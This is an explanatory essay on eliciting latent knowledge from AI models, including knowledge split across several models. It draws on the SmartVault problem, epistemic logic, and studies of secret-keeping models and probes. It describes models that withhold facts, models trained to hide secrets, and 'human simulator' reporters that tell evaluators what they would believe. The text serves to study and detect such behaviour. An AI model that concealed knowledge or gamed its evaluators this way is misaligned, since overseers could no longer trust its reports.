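# Eliciting knowledge that is spread across several AI models and reported by none of them

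## What it means for several models to know something that none of them reports

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows, rather than what the person evaluating its answers would believe. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed it for a single model in a 2021 report. When several models each see a different part of a system, the facts that settle a question may be split among them. Every model may then respond honestly without giving the answer, because none of them knows it. The models may also withhold the facts they have.

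Research on what language models encode without saying is relevant here, and so is epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge. Computer scientists have worked in epistemic logic since the 1980s on what a group can know when none of its members knows it.

### What a model knows

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. When the model processes a text, it computes more numbers, called activations, layer by layer. From the last layer's activations, it computes a score for every word or word fragment that could come next, and it uses these scores to choose each word or fragment of its answer. So anything the model works out about a question is in its activations first, and may not appear in its answer.

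Researchers still disagree about whether any of this counts as knowledge. They used to say that a model knew a fact if it correctly completed a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is ...". *Defining Knowledge* (2024) criticizes that test because models often complete one wording correctly but fail on a paraphrase, and because it seems odd to say that a model knows Lionel Messi plays for Inter Miami if it does not know that he lives in Miami. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, argue that language models have "instrumental knowledge", meaning certain abilities, and that this knowledge can include, to varying degrees, the structured picture of the world that people have.

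A weaker definition of knowledge is enough for someone trying to get information out of a model. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) pairs a question's correct answers with plausible wrong ones and measures knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations. In tests of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 factual questions, the probe ranked answers better than any output-based score, by an average of 40% in relative terms. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts.

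Some of this gap may be detectable without looking inside the models. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 times whether a conclusion followed from given premises. Half the conclusions were valid, but the model answered YES every time. A probe on its activations separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model's output scores for YES and NO already separated them with a score of 0.89. The model always answered YES because the YES score was always higher, and moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. At 8 billion parameters, the probe added almost nothing to the output scores. When models wrote free answers instead, ten surface features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, which is a reason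 to treat the 40% with some caution.

A successful probe also shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. Latent knowledge here means information that a model has and uses but does not state in its answers. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, add that "latent" means hidden from the party who asks. The model may observe the fact directly, infer it, or not know it either. They also distinguish truthful answers, which are true, from honest answers, which give the value to which the model assigns the highest probability.

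### Two clocks

In an invented example, a camera films a vault, a recorder stores the film, and a guard watches the footage on a screen. An auditor (the person or model trying to find out what other models know) wants to learn whether the footage is a replay. Model A looks after the camera and knows whether its clock is shifted. Model B looks after the recorder and knows whether its clock is shifted. The footage is a replay if and only if exactly one clock is shifted. Each clock is shifted with probability 1/2, independently of the other, and everyone involved knows the rule and the probabilities.

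| Camera's clock | Recorder's clock | Footage | A's probability of a replay | B's probability of a replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| shifted | shifted | live | 50% | 50% |
| shifted | right | replay | 50% | 50% |
| right | shifted | replay | 50% | 50% |
| right | right | live | 50% | 50% |

Suppose A knows that the camera's clock is shifted. The footage is then a replay exactly when the recorder's clock is right, and A puts the chance of that at 1/2. If A instead knows that the camera's clock is right, the footage is a replay exactly when the recorder's clock is shifted, and the chance is again 1/2. The same holds for B with the clocks exchanged. Both models therefore honestly report 50% in all four rows of the table, although anyone who has both facts can read the answer off it. In information-theoretic terms, each fact alone carries zero bits about whether the footage is a replay, and the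 two together carry one bit. Facts are complementary when they give little or no information about the answer separately but a lot together.

This case is extreme because the odds are even. If the recorder's clock were shifted with probability 0.9, A would put the chance of a replay at 10% when the camera's clock is shifted and at 90% when it is right, so A's forecast would reveal what it knows about the camera's clock. Most real cases will fall between these two.

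Honesty does not help with the vault question itself. Friedl and colleagues define an answer as honest if the model considers no other answer more probable, so at 50% both "replay" and "live" are honest. Even an auditor who solved ELK perfectly for both A and B would not learn which is true by asking each of them about the footage. The auditor would get the answer by asking two questions about the clocks instead.

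### Distributed knowledge

Epistemic logic calls what A and B have between them distributed knowledge. In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) say that a group has distributed knowledge of a claim if someone who knew everything that any member knows would know the claim. They had networks of computers in mind, and one of their examples is deadlock, where each process waits for another in a circle and no process can observe the whole circle. They call it "fact discovery" when a group goes from having distributed knowledge of a claim to having a member who knows it.

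Formally, a group has distributed knowledge of a claim if the claim is true in every situation that no member can rule out. If P_i is the set of situations that member i cannot rule out, the claim must be true in every situation in the intersection of all the P_i.

Suppose the camera's clock is shifted and the recorder's is right. A cannot rule out the first or second row of the table. The footage is live in one and a replay in the other, so A does not know which it is. B cannot rule out the second or fourth row, so B does not know either. Only the second row is in both sets. The footage is a replay in that row, so A and B have distributed knowledge that it is a replay.

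Common knowledge is at the opposite end of the scale from distributed knowledge. A claim is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on indefinitely. The rule about the clocks is common knowledge in the vault, but the replay is far from it. In Halpern and Moses's ordering, common knowledge of a claim implies that everyone knows it, which implies that someone knows it, which implies that the group has distributed knowledge of it. They also note that these levels become equivalent when the members work from a shared memory. If two models read and write the same complete log and know nothing beyond it, neither knows anything the other doesn't.

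Distributed knowledge also differs from majority opinion and averaging, because those use only the members' answers, while distributed knowledge depends on the facts behind them. Both forecasts are 50% in every row of the table, so their average is always 50%, and no other formula that uses only the forecasts can distinguish the rows, even with a hundred more copies of A.

The definition assumes that what the members know is true. Actual models can be wrong about their own piece, and when the pieces are complementary, one error can make the joint answer wrong. If A is mistaken about the camera's clock and B is right about the recorder's, combining their pieces gives the opposite of the true answer, with full confidence.

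### What the members can and cannot tell each other

Ågotnes and Wáng (2016), in *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, suggest thinking of distributed knowledge as the knowledge of a third party who has access to what every member knew before anyone spoke. They show that the members cannot always gain this knowledge by talking. One example is the claim "the camera's clock is shifted and B does not know it". A knows the first half and B, aware of its own ignorance, knows the second, so the group has distributed knowledge of the whole claim. But B can never know the whole claim, because it becomes false as soon as A tells B about the clock. Ågotnes and Wáng introduce a separate operator for what is true once the group has shared everything.

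For a plain fact such as the replay, the distinction doesn't matter, because discussing the footage doesn't change whether it is a replay. The distinction matters when an auditor wants to know what each model knew. "Neither model could have told that this was a replay" may be true on Monday and false on Tuesday because the auditor put the two models in touch, so a question about what they knew needs to specify a date.

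A second, deeper difficulty is that a group can know something, in the formal sense, that does not follow from the sentences its members know and could say. *Group Knowledge Isn't Always Distributed* (van der Hoek, van Linder and Meyer, 1995) gives a counterexample to what it calls the principle of full communication, that everything a group knows follows from such sentences. The example has two agents, six situations and one basic fact, which is true in four situations and false in two. One agent rules out the first false case but not the second, and the other agent does the reverse. Together they have ruled out every case in which the fact is false, so the group knows it. But no sentence of their language distinguishes the two false cases, so neither agent can say which one it has ruled out. In the situation in question, both agents know exactly the same sentences, and the fact does not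 follow from them.

*Varieties of Distributed Knowledge* (Galimullin and Kuijer, 2025) traces two rival definitions of distributed knowledge to this gap. One counts only what the members can express. The other, which is more common and is the one given above, counts whatever they can tell apart, however they might share it. The paper mentions merging databases or neural networks as a possible way. Anything that counts as distributed knowledge under the first definition also counts under the second, but the reverse is not always true.

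This gap need not worry an auditor in the vault example. Van der Hoek and colleagues prove that it closes when there are finitely many situations and any two of them can be told apart by some sentence, and the four rows of the table meet that condition. English can also express far more than the small language of the counterexample. But a model's activations might distinguish cases that neither the model nor the auditor has words for. Questioning would then not reveal the difference, though reading the activations directly might. How often this happens is an empirical question.

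*Resolving Asynchronous Distributed Knowledge* (Balbiani, van Ditmarsch and Lerouvillois, 2026) drops the usual assumption that everybody notices when a group shares what it knows. If Anne and Bill pool their facts out of Cath's sight, Cath still considers it possible that Anne does not know the conclusion. Likewise, an auditor who cannot see every channel between A and B cannot tell whether they have already compared clocks.

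### Three cases and an order of work

From outside, one silence looks much like another. Three quite different arrangements can lie behind it, and they call for different methods.

One model may know the answer and withhold it. In the vault example, this would happen if A had access to both clocks and still said 50%. Researchers can build such models on purpose. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models trained to give hints that point to one secret word but never state it. A model can also withhold an answer without any purpose, as the small model that answered YES 1,200 times did. In both cases a single model has the answer, and the task is to extract it from that model.

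The pieces may instead be split among the models, each of which would report its own if asked. The knowledge then goes unreported because nobody asks about the clocks, or because the facts come out and nobody combines them, as happens to human groups in what psychologists call hidden-profile experiments. Better lie detection would not help, since no model is being dishonest.

The pieces may also be split between models that withhold them. This is the hardest arrangement, partly because an auditor who extracts A's piece but not B's is still at 50%, where the work began, and sees no sign of progress. A probe trained to detect "this footage is a replay" would correctly find nothing in either model, since neither model's knowledge of its own clock is enough to reveal a replay. The probe has to look for each model's knowledge of its clock instead. A and B may also have talked unobserved, so an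 auditor who has established that the pieces started out split cannot assume that they still are.

The auditor therefore starts with the question, writing down which facts would settle it (in the vault example, two facts about clocks) and which model is in a position to know each. The auditor then asks each model for its own piece, which takes little effort and is enough if the models will answer once asked the right question. If there is reason to doubt the answers, the auditor turns to methods for drawing out what a single model withholds and to reading activations. All the pieces then have to reach one reasoner who can use them together. If the models can choose what to disclose, the auditor may also need to reward disclosure or have the models argue against each other before a judge. Finally, the joint answer needs its own check, because one false piece is enough to reverse it.

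## Why training for good answers does not secure honest ones, and what several models add

An auditor who controls a model's training can try to find out what it knows by asking questions, rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones. This can work directly only on questions whose answers people can check. For the rest, the auditor has to hope that truthful answering carries over. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why it might not, and Friedl and colleagues (2026) turned part of that explanation into a theorem. Both works deal with a single model. When the knowledge is split among several models, the same problem remains, and the auditor faces another, because possibly none of them has worked out the answer.

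### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu's example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. An AI operates the devices. Its main part is a predictor, a model that takes in camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage the camera will record if the vault carries out those actions. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, another model learns to predict their judgments, and the AI searches for the sequence of actions with the best-looking predicted footage.

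Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. The footage shows a diamond on its pedestal whether a sequence stops a robber, swaps the diamond for a fake, or puts a picture in front of the camera, so the search treats all three alike. The owner could keep adding cameras, but a system that plans well enough might get around all of them.

However, to predict what a tampered camera would record, the predictor must have taken the tampering into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a reporter, a component that learns to use the predictor's internal state to answer questions. If the reporter answers no to "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?", the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the theft would have worked.

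People can supply reliable training answers only for cases they understand. So the simplest proposal is to let a weak AI run the vault for a while. Any tampering it attempts is crude and visible, so people label these cases correctly, and the reporter trains on their labels. The hope is that the reporter will then also answer honestly about plans nobody can follow.

### Two reporters with the same training loss

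To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows mark what depends on what. Given some observations, one can use the network to calculate how probable each variable's values are. They assume that people reason with a Bayes net too, but one with different variables.

The desired reporter is the direct translator, which puts what the predictor has inferred into human terms. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what is at each point in space, while the human net has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's bag". The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then sets the human variable to match.

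They fear a reporter called the human simulator. It takes only the actions and the predicted footage from the predictor, runs a copy of human reasoning on them, and reports what a human would conclude. It uses nothing else the predictor has worked out.

In the training cases, people draw the right conclusion from the footage, so both reporters answer every question correctly and have the same training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Their answers differ only once a more capable AI finds a way to deceive the camera. The direct translator then reports that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If the people labelling the cases make mistakes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces those mistakes.

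Real models do not reason with tidy Bayes nets, but Christiano and colleagues argue that a method meant to work however the predictor reasons must also work in this simple case.

### Builder and breaker

That reply reflects their research method, which they describe as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training method. The breaker describes a situation in which it might fail, including how the predictor works and which bad reporter training could produce. The builder can object that the situation is inconsistent, or that the method would find the good reporter after all. If no objection holds, the builder needs a new method. A single plausible counterexample is enough, even if it is unlikely, because the researchers want a method that keeps working when AI systems are far more capable than people.

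An answer counts as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is clearly wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. This standard has no formal definition of knowing. Its clearest sign that a model knows an event took place is that the model correctly predicts the event's observable consequences while denying that it happened.

In one of the builder's proposals, a trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool colleagues who are watching, and then labels the case herself. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of, and the operator exploits one of them. An observer who thinks of only a few others finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer therefore gets some training cases wrong, while the direct translator does not.

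The breaker responds with a better simulator that checks all hundred flaws. It matches the operator's labels every time but still misses an attack based on physics that no human knows. The builder can try to teach people more physics with the help of AI assistants. But the predictor might acquire some of its knowledge with fewer resources than any process that people could follow, and then the simulator would still miss some attacks with any practical amount of resources.

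### Penalizing the wrong kind of reporter

If better labels cannot separate the two reporters, the builder can add a regularizer, which is a penalty in the loss, based on how a reporter arrives at its answers.

One proposal is to penalize computation time. The human simulator must infer what happened from the footage, whereas the direct translator can reuse the predictor's reasoning. The breaker's counterexample is an enormous predictor. If its net has 10^13 variables, just looking up the relevant ones may take longer than running the much smaller human net. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less convincing than their others, because a clever choice of training cases might force the simulator to do very hard reasoning. They leave the question open.

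Another proposal brings in a second predictor. The direct translator works like a dictionary for one particular predictor. It might find out whether there is a diamond in the room by comparing the 38th variable with the 187th, and it would give nonsense if those variables meant something else. The human simulator reads only footage and actions, so it works with almost any predictor. The builder can therefore penalize reporters that are easy to satisfy. Let L(P) be the size of a predictor P plus a measure of how implausible the reporter's answers look to a human when P supplies its input. Training searches for an alternative predictor P′ that makes L as small as possible, and the penalty is

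L(P) − L(P′) + the size of the reporter.

The difference is large for the human simulator, because a much simpler P′ is enough. It is smaller for the direct translator, because P′ has to contain much of the structure that the dictionary refers to.

A bad reporter can get around this by storing a description of the real predictor. Before each answer, it quickly checks whether the predictor it is reading matches the description. If not, it gives nonsense, and otherwise it simulates a human. It therefore works with exactly one predictor and avoids the penalty. Storing the description takes some space, but not much if the predictor is simple to describe. A predictor built on low-level physics could be that simple, because its huge number of variables would all follow the same few laws.

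The third proposal compares the reporter's answers across many inputs, since a reporter that makes each answer convincing by itself may contradict itself from one answer to another. In an example from Christiano and colleagues, some plans repeatedly access one location in memory, which looks innocent but often corrupts the camera. For these plans, the predictor's probability is 49% for tampering and 1% for the vault really stopping the robber, so the diamond will look safe about half the time. A human who sees nothing special in the memory access gives each explanation a probability of 1%.

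The human simulator starts from the prediction that the diamond will look safe half the time and explains it using the odds a human would assign. It reports tampering in about 25% of cases, a diamond that really is safe in another 25%, and hardly ever both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator's answers don't show this pattern, so the builder can penalize the pattern.

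But the bad reporter only has to look consistent under the checks people can apply. It can adjust its answers to remove the suspicious pattern if it can detect in which direction human expectations are wrong. An intermediate model, perhaps twice as large as the human net, might be enough to detect this, even if the predictor is a trillion times larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight and think that a consistency check which favours the direct translator may well exist. All of these arguments are theoretical and have not been tested in experiments. Christiano gave about even odds that a solution for the worst case is possible.

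### The impossibility theorem

Friedl and colleagues prove a theorem about training that judges a model only by its answers. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose arrows represent causal influence. Chance nodes represent facts about the environment, decision nodes represent the model's choices, and utility nodes represent what training rewards. An arrow from a chance node to a decision node means that the model can observe that fact when it decides.

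In their example, a model receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather. Sunshine influences the measurements, but the developers have no measurement of sunshine itself. The diagram therefore has no arrow from sunshine to the reward, and the developers cannot check an answer about sunshine against the facts.

A change in circumstances, such as a jammed wind gauge, appears in the diagram as a change in the probabilities of some variable. Friedl and colleagues call a model robustly capable over a set of circumstances if it earns the highest expected reward possible in each of them. The reward comes from an evaluator, who accepts the answer that the evaluator itself considers most probable. The theorem has three premises:

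- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training circumstances.
- The evaluator does make mistakes in some circumstances outside training.
- The training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable models. For all the developers know, it may produce any model that does as well as possible throughout training.

It follows that training may produce an evaluation simulator, their more general term for the human simulator, instead of an honest model.

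The proof compares two goals. The first rewards the answer that is most probable given what the model observes, and the second rewards the answer that the evaluator would accept. During training the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals. A model that optimizes for the second goal everywhere does as well as possible in training, so by the third premise training may produce it. Outside training, there is a case in which the evaluator is wrong, and there the model gives the evaluator's wrong answer even though it has an accurate picture of the world.

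If mistakes during training follow a pattern that the model can learn, then under some technical conditions every robustly capable model is dishonest.

The theorem depends mostly on its third premise, that training may produce any model with perfect results. Anyone who accepts that premise has accepted nearly all of the conclusion. Still, the theorem shows that part of the difficulty has nothing to do with translating between the predictor's concepts and human ones. Friedl and colleagues assume that the model and the developers describe the world with the same variables, so no translation is needed, yet training could still produce the evaluation simulator.

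The theorem also leaves room for solutions. A strategy that looks at internal states can distinguish between models that give the same answers, so it need not be indifferent between them. Christiano and colleagues' penalties are attempts at such a strategy. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) also uses internal states, looking for patterns in the activations that track the truth even when the output is unreliable. And the theorem only rules out certainty, so a strategy that produced an honest model 99 times out of 100 would be compatible with it and useful to many auditors.

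### When no model has worked out the answer

The SmartVault's predictor takes in the whole scene, but developers could instead divide the work among many models. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler described advanced AI as a collection of services, each with a limited task, rather than as a single agent. The Alignment Forum post "Eliciting Latent Knowledge in Comprehensive AI Services Models" discusses ELK in that setting.

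In an appendix, Christiano and colleagues describe a problem close to the many-model one. They imagine a predictor that contains an inner model and runs an algorithm that the inner model has selected. Either may have knowledge of its own, so ELK for the large model becomes two smaller ELK problems. They expect realistic systems to contain a messy collection of such parts. They mention that a reporter may have to combine what it gets from an inner part with other information, but they do not pursue this.

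In the example of the vault with two clocks, the missing step is combining. The rest of this analysis is an inference from that example and the two works above, not a published result.

The SmartVault's predictor has to represent tampering because its task depends on it. Neither A's work on the camera nor B's on the recorder depends on whether the footage is a replay. If A wrongly answers "live", this isn't a failure under Christiano and colleagues' conditions, because A does not know that it is wrong and has no latent answer for a direct translator to translate.

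A third model could change this if it received messages from A and B and had to predict what a visitor would see on opening the vault and comparing the room with the screen. It could only do this well by comparing the clocks, so it would come to represent the replay. The auditor would then face the ordinary ELK problem with one predictor.

Friedl and colleagues' diagrams show precisely how a joint reporter differs from the models. In a diagram of the vault, arrows run from both clocks to the replay. Only the camera's clock has an arrow to A's decision, and only the recorder's clock has one to B's. They say that a model is "in a position to correctly guess" a fact if, whatever the model observes, one value is the most probable and is practically always the true one. A reporter with arrows from both clocks is in that position, and neither A nor B is.

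They prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable model in this position gives true answers exactly when it gives honest ones. So a joint reporter that was both honest and capable would be enough to get true answers.

What honesty means is less obvious for a joint reporter, because there is no single model whose belief it could report. The natural standard is the most probable answer given the combined knowledge of A and B. To meet it, the reporter has to translate both pieces of knowledge and then draw the inference that neither model has drawn.

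### One reporter per model or one over all

The auditor can train one reporter for each model or a single reporter that reads the internal states of all of them.

With one reporter per model, the reporter for A answers whether the camera's clock is shifted, the reporter for B answers whether the recorder's clock is shifted, and the auditor applies the rule. Each reporter is asked about a fact its model uses in its own work, so the SmartVault argument that the model must contain the knowledge applies to each model separately. Labels are easier to get because a technician can open the camera and read the clock. The inference from the clocks to the replay also happens outside the models, where anyone can check it.

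However, the auditor has to know in advance which facts matter and how they fit together, which is easy for two clocks but may be impossible for a thousand services. Errors also accumulate. Suppose the answer depends on whether an odd number of clocks is shifted, and each of n reporters is right with probability p, independently of the others. The joint answer is then right with probability (1 + (2p − 1)^n)/2. For p = 0.9, this is 82% with two clocks and 55% with ten, barely better than a coin toss.

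Each separate reporter may also be a human simulator. Suppose someone has falsified the clocks' displays to hide any shift, and both reporters always answer that their clock is right. The auditor will always conclude that the footage is live. That conclusion is wrong when exactly one clock is shifted, but true when both are, because the two false reports cancel out. An auditor who tests only the final conclusions will miss some of the false reports, and should also test the report on each clock.

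A single reporter over both models answers the question about the replay directly, so nobody has to list the relevant facts first. It might also use distinctions in the activations that nobody has a word for. But it has to be trained on labels about replays, which are harder to verify than labels about clocks. Suppose the only replays in the training set are crude ones, in which the footage visibly jumps, and A's activations encode the footage. A reporter that compares the clocks and one that looks for jumps would both get every training case right. On a smooth replay, the one that looks for jumps would answer "live", as the guard would.

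The impossibility theorem applies unchanged to the joint reporter, because the proof does not depend on where a model's information comes from. Reading more models gives the reporter better information, but it doesn't make training more likely to produce a reporter that uses it.

Splitting the knowledge may even make a penalty on computation time less useful. The penalty was supposed to favour the direct translator because it can reuse the predictor's reasoning. In the vault, no model has done the last step of the reasoning, so an honest joint reporter has to do it. That step is one comparison for two clocks, but it could be a long calculation for an answer that depends on hundreds of pieces. Looking for jumps in the footage takes the same computation as before, so the penalty could then favour the wrong reporter.

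The two designs can be combined. Christiano and colleagues suggest in a footnote that a reporter that people trust on one narrow question could help train a general reporter, which would have to agree with it. In the vault, the auditor could first establish trustworthy reporters for the clocks and then train the joint reporter to agree with them and with the rule. The trusted reporters are essential because a joint reporter that always answers "right", "right" and "live" satisfies the rule, so checking its answers against each other would not expose it.

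### Questioning the models separately

Police question suspects in separate rooms because two people who cannot talk to each other find it hard to tell the same false story. Christiano and colleagues point to a similar result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. In an interactive proof, a powerful prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim. A single prover can work out the most convincing thing to say, whether or not it is true. If there are two provers who cannot communicate, their answers have to be consistent even though neither knows what the verifier has asked the other. Honesty is therefore their best strategy for a much larger class of problems than it is for a single prover.

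Christiano and colleagues use this as an analogy for checking one reporter on many inputs. With several models, separate questioning exposes false answers only where the models' knowledge overlaps. It doesn't help the auditor in the vault, where all four combinations of clocks are possible and no answer about the camera's clock can contradict an answer about the recorder's. If another service also kept a log of the camera's clock, the auditor could compare that log with A's answer, but would still have only B's answer about the recorder's clock.

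For practical use, Christiano and colleagues recommend training many different reporters for the same predictor and treating a plan as dangerous if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a faulty reporter will probably be simulating humans, and a simulated human would not report tampering that humans cannot see. A single alarm therefore deserves attention even if every other reporter disagrees. This no longer holds if training rewards reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with each other.

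Asking many reporters for A about a replay would not help, because none of them has the recorder's clock. The auditor could raise the alarm whenever any clock is shifted. With two clocks, this catches every replay, but one alarm in three is false because the footage is live when both clocks are shifted. With ten clocks and a replay whenever an odd number of them is shifted, the alarm would go off in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible cases, although only 512 of them are replays. It makes more sense to use the many reporters on a single piece. Several reporters for A can all answer whether the camera's clock is shifted, and if even one says that it is, the auditor has a reason to check the clock.

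## Getting a single model to reveal what it withholds

Suppose model A denies knowing anything about the camera's clock, and the auditor doubts it. The auditor's options depend on the access A's owner allows. With access to text only, the auditor can send A messages and read its replies. Some owners also let outsiders write the first words of a reply for the model to continue, or see the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. An auditor who can also read A's activations can train probes on them, or pass them to another model that describes what they contain. In 2025, outside auditors who tested models before release generally had access to text only, according to *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*.

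Training A to give good answers may teach it to report what its evaluators believe rather than what it knows. To test how well an elicitation method works, researchers need models that withhold a fact the researchers already know, and the easiest way to get such a model is to build one.

### Models trained to keep a secret

For that 2025 paper, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further) open models with 9 and 70 billion parameters to create three kinds of secret-keeping model. Each model uses a fact in its tasks but denies having it.

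The Taboo models play a guessing game in which they give hints about a word, such as "gold" or "moon", but never say it. The word appears nowhere in their training data. The coded-instruction model receives two instructions in every prompt, one in plain English and one in Base64, an encoding that makes text look like random characters. It follows both but refuses to reveal the encoded one. The gender models give advice that fits a user of one gender, but claim not to know the user's gender. In their training examples, the answer to a question about daily iron intake is 18 mg in the female version and 8 mg in the male version.

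A smaller language model acted as the auditor. It was given the type of secret to look for, one prompt, the reply, and the output of one elicitation method. It had one guess at the word or the gender and five at the coded instruction. Another model scored the best of those five for closeness in meaning to the actual instruction.

Some methods need only text. The auditor can begin the model's reply so that the natural continuation states the secret. It can have the model write the user's next message instead of its own, on the theory that training taught only the assistant character to withhold the secret. Or it can fill the prompt with examples of assistants revealing secrets.

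Other methods require access to the model's activations. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would produce if it stopped computing there. A related method looks for the words whose internal representations are most similar to the activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that breaks activations down into components, which people or models can then label. Researchers can also add random noise to the activations, hoping to disrupt the concealment more than the knowledge.

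The table shows the auditor's results when the prompts demanded the secret outright. The figures for the coded instruction are closeness scores. For the gender, guessing would score 50%.

| What the auditor had besides the prompt and reply | Secret word | Coded instruction | User's gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1% | 13% | 50% |
| A reply that the auditor began | 4% | 96% | 95% |
| A user's message that the model wrote | 7% | 97% | 98% |
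| A reply after many examples of revealed secrets | 2% | 18% | 56% |
| The best reading of activations | 4% | 52% | 87% |
| A reply with noise in the activations | 1% | 17% | 57% |

Text-only methods clearly worked best for the coded instruction and the gender, while nothing worked well for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues attribute the failure partly to training, which strongly suppresses one particular English word. Asking for the word in another language noticeably improved the results. A Taboo model can also refuse a demand without using the word, so the word may be missing from its activations then.

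The results were quite different when the prompts were ordinary requests, such as asking for a hint. To give a hint about "gold", the model has to use the word internally. The auditor guessed the word from the hint alone in 42% of cases, and in 85% when it also had a good reading of the activations. So an auditor who wants to read A's knowledge of the clock should record A's activations while A does work that depends on the clock, such as putting times on the footage, rather than while A denies knowing anything.

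No single way of reading activations was best for every secret. Labelled components from the sparse autoencoder raised the success rate for gender from 52% to 85%, the best result for that secret, but were the least useful for the secret word. Guesses at the coded instruction were slightly worse with the logit lens than with no activation reading. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which method suits the secret.

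The experiments also limited the auditor to one exchange. Cywiński and colleagues acknowledge that a person who talked to these models for longer might have found the secrets without any special method.

### Answers that a model recognizes but never gives

Unlike the secret-keeping models, which were trained to hide facts, the ordinary models in Gekhman and colleagues' *Inside-Out* (2025) had no such training. The paper measures a model's knowledge as the share of pairs of correct and wrong answers in which the correct one scores higher, so the result depends on where the scores come from.

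Gekhman and colleagues compared the score from a probe on a model's activations with three scores based on the model's output: the probability that it generates the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that it replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

One of the test questions was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, three of which mentioned BMW. This gave eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. A Gemma model with 9 billion parameters ranked only three pairs correctly when answers were scored by its probability of generating them, because "BMW" came first and "Volvo Buses" last. It ranked five correctly when they were scored by its probability of replying "True". The probe ranked all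 eight correctly, although the model had not produced "Volvo Buses" once in 1,000 attempts.

The probe's average relative advantage over the best output-based score was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A smaller test on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters gave 12.5%. Four models are too few to tell whether size or something else explains the differences. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the later stages of training may concentrate probability on one answer at the expense of others that the model could still recognize as correct.

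Recognizing an answer is easier for a model than producing it. Asking the model to judge a proposed answer gave the best output-based score in every setting. When the researchers sampled 1,000 answers and let the probe choose among them, accuracy rose only from 21% to 24%, but it would have reached 32% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. An auditor who gets nothing from open questions can therefore propose answers and see how the model scores them. This is easy when the question is whether a clock is shifted or right, but much harder when the auditor cannot list the possible answers.

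### How to train a probe

To build a probe for A's knowledge of the clock, a technician sets the camera's clock at random many times and writes down each setting. Each time, the auditor records the activations of one of A's layers as a list of numbers, h. The probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability p that the clock is shifted:

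p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b to minimize the average loss, which is −log p when the clock was shifted and −log(1 − p) when it was right. This is a linear probe, because it only computes a weighted sum plus a constant before applying σ. The probe is deliberately simple because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from A. The auditor then tests the probe on settings not used in training.

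The labelled cases need to be chosen carefully. If the technician shifts the clock only at night, the probe may learn to detect darkness. Gekhman and colleagues faced a similar risk, that their probe would learn facts from its training questions, so they kept every person and company in those questions out of the test. They also trained mostly on questions the model answered correctly. If the model doesn't know the answer, its activations probably contain nothing for the probe to learn from.

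### Training without labels

Nobody can label cases that are beyond human judgment. In 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues introduced contrast-consistent search, which trains a probe without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. The auditor takes a question such as "Is the camera's clock shifted?" and makes two copies, one followed by "Yes" and the other by "No". The model processes both. The auditor subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" copies from each "Yes" copy, and does the same for the "No" copies, so that the probe can't simply detect which word came last. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two copies being true, the loss is

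(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The left-hand term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the other term penalizes the probe unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. The loss is 0.01 for p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.1, 0.25 if both are 0.5, and 1.45 if both are 0.9.

This formula doesn't refer to truth, so any property that one copy has and the other lacks gives a low loss, including "this is what the technician believes". The probe may therefore track the technician's beliefs, as the human simulator does in the SmartVault example. The method also doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true".

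In 2023, Mallen and colleagues created "quirky" models, an early way to test probes on models with unreliable output. They trained the models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Researchers could then train a probe on prompts without "Bob" and check whether it still found the right answers on prompts that included the name.

### Stress tests of 2026

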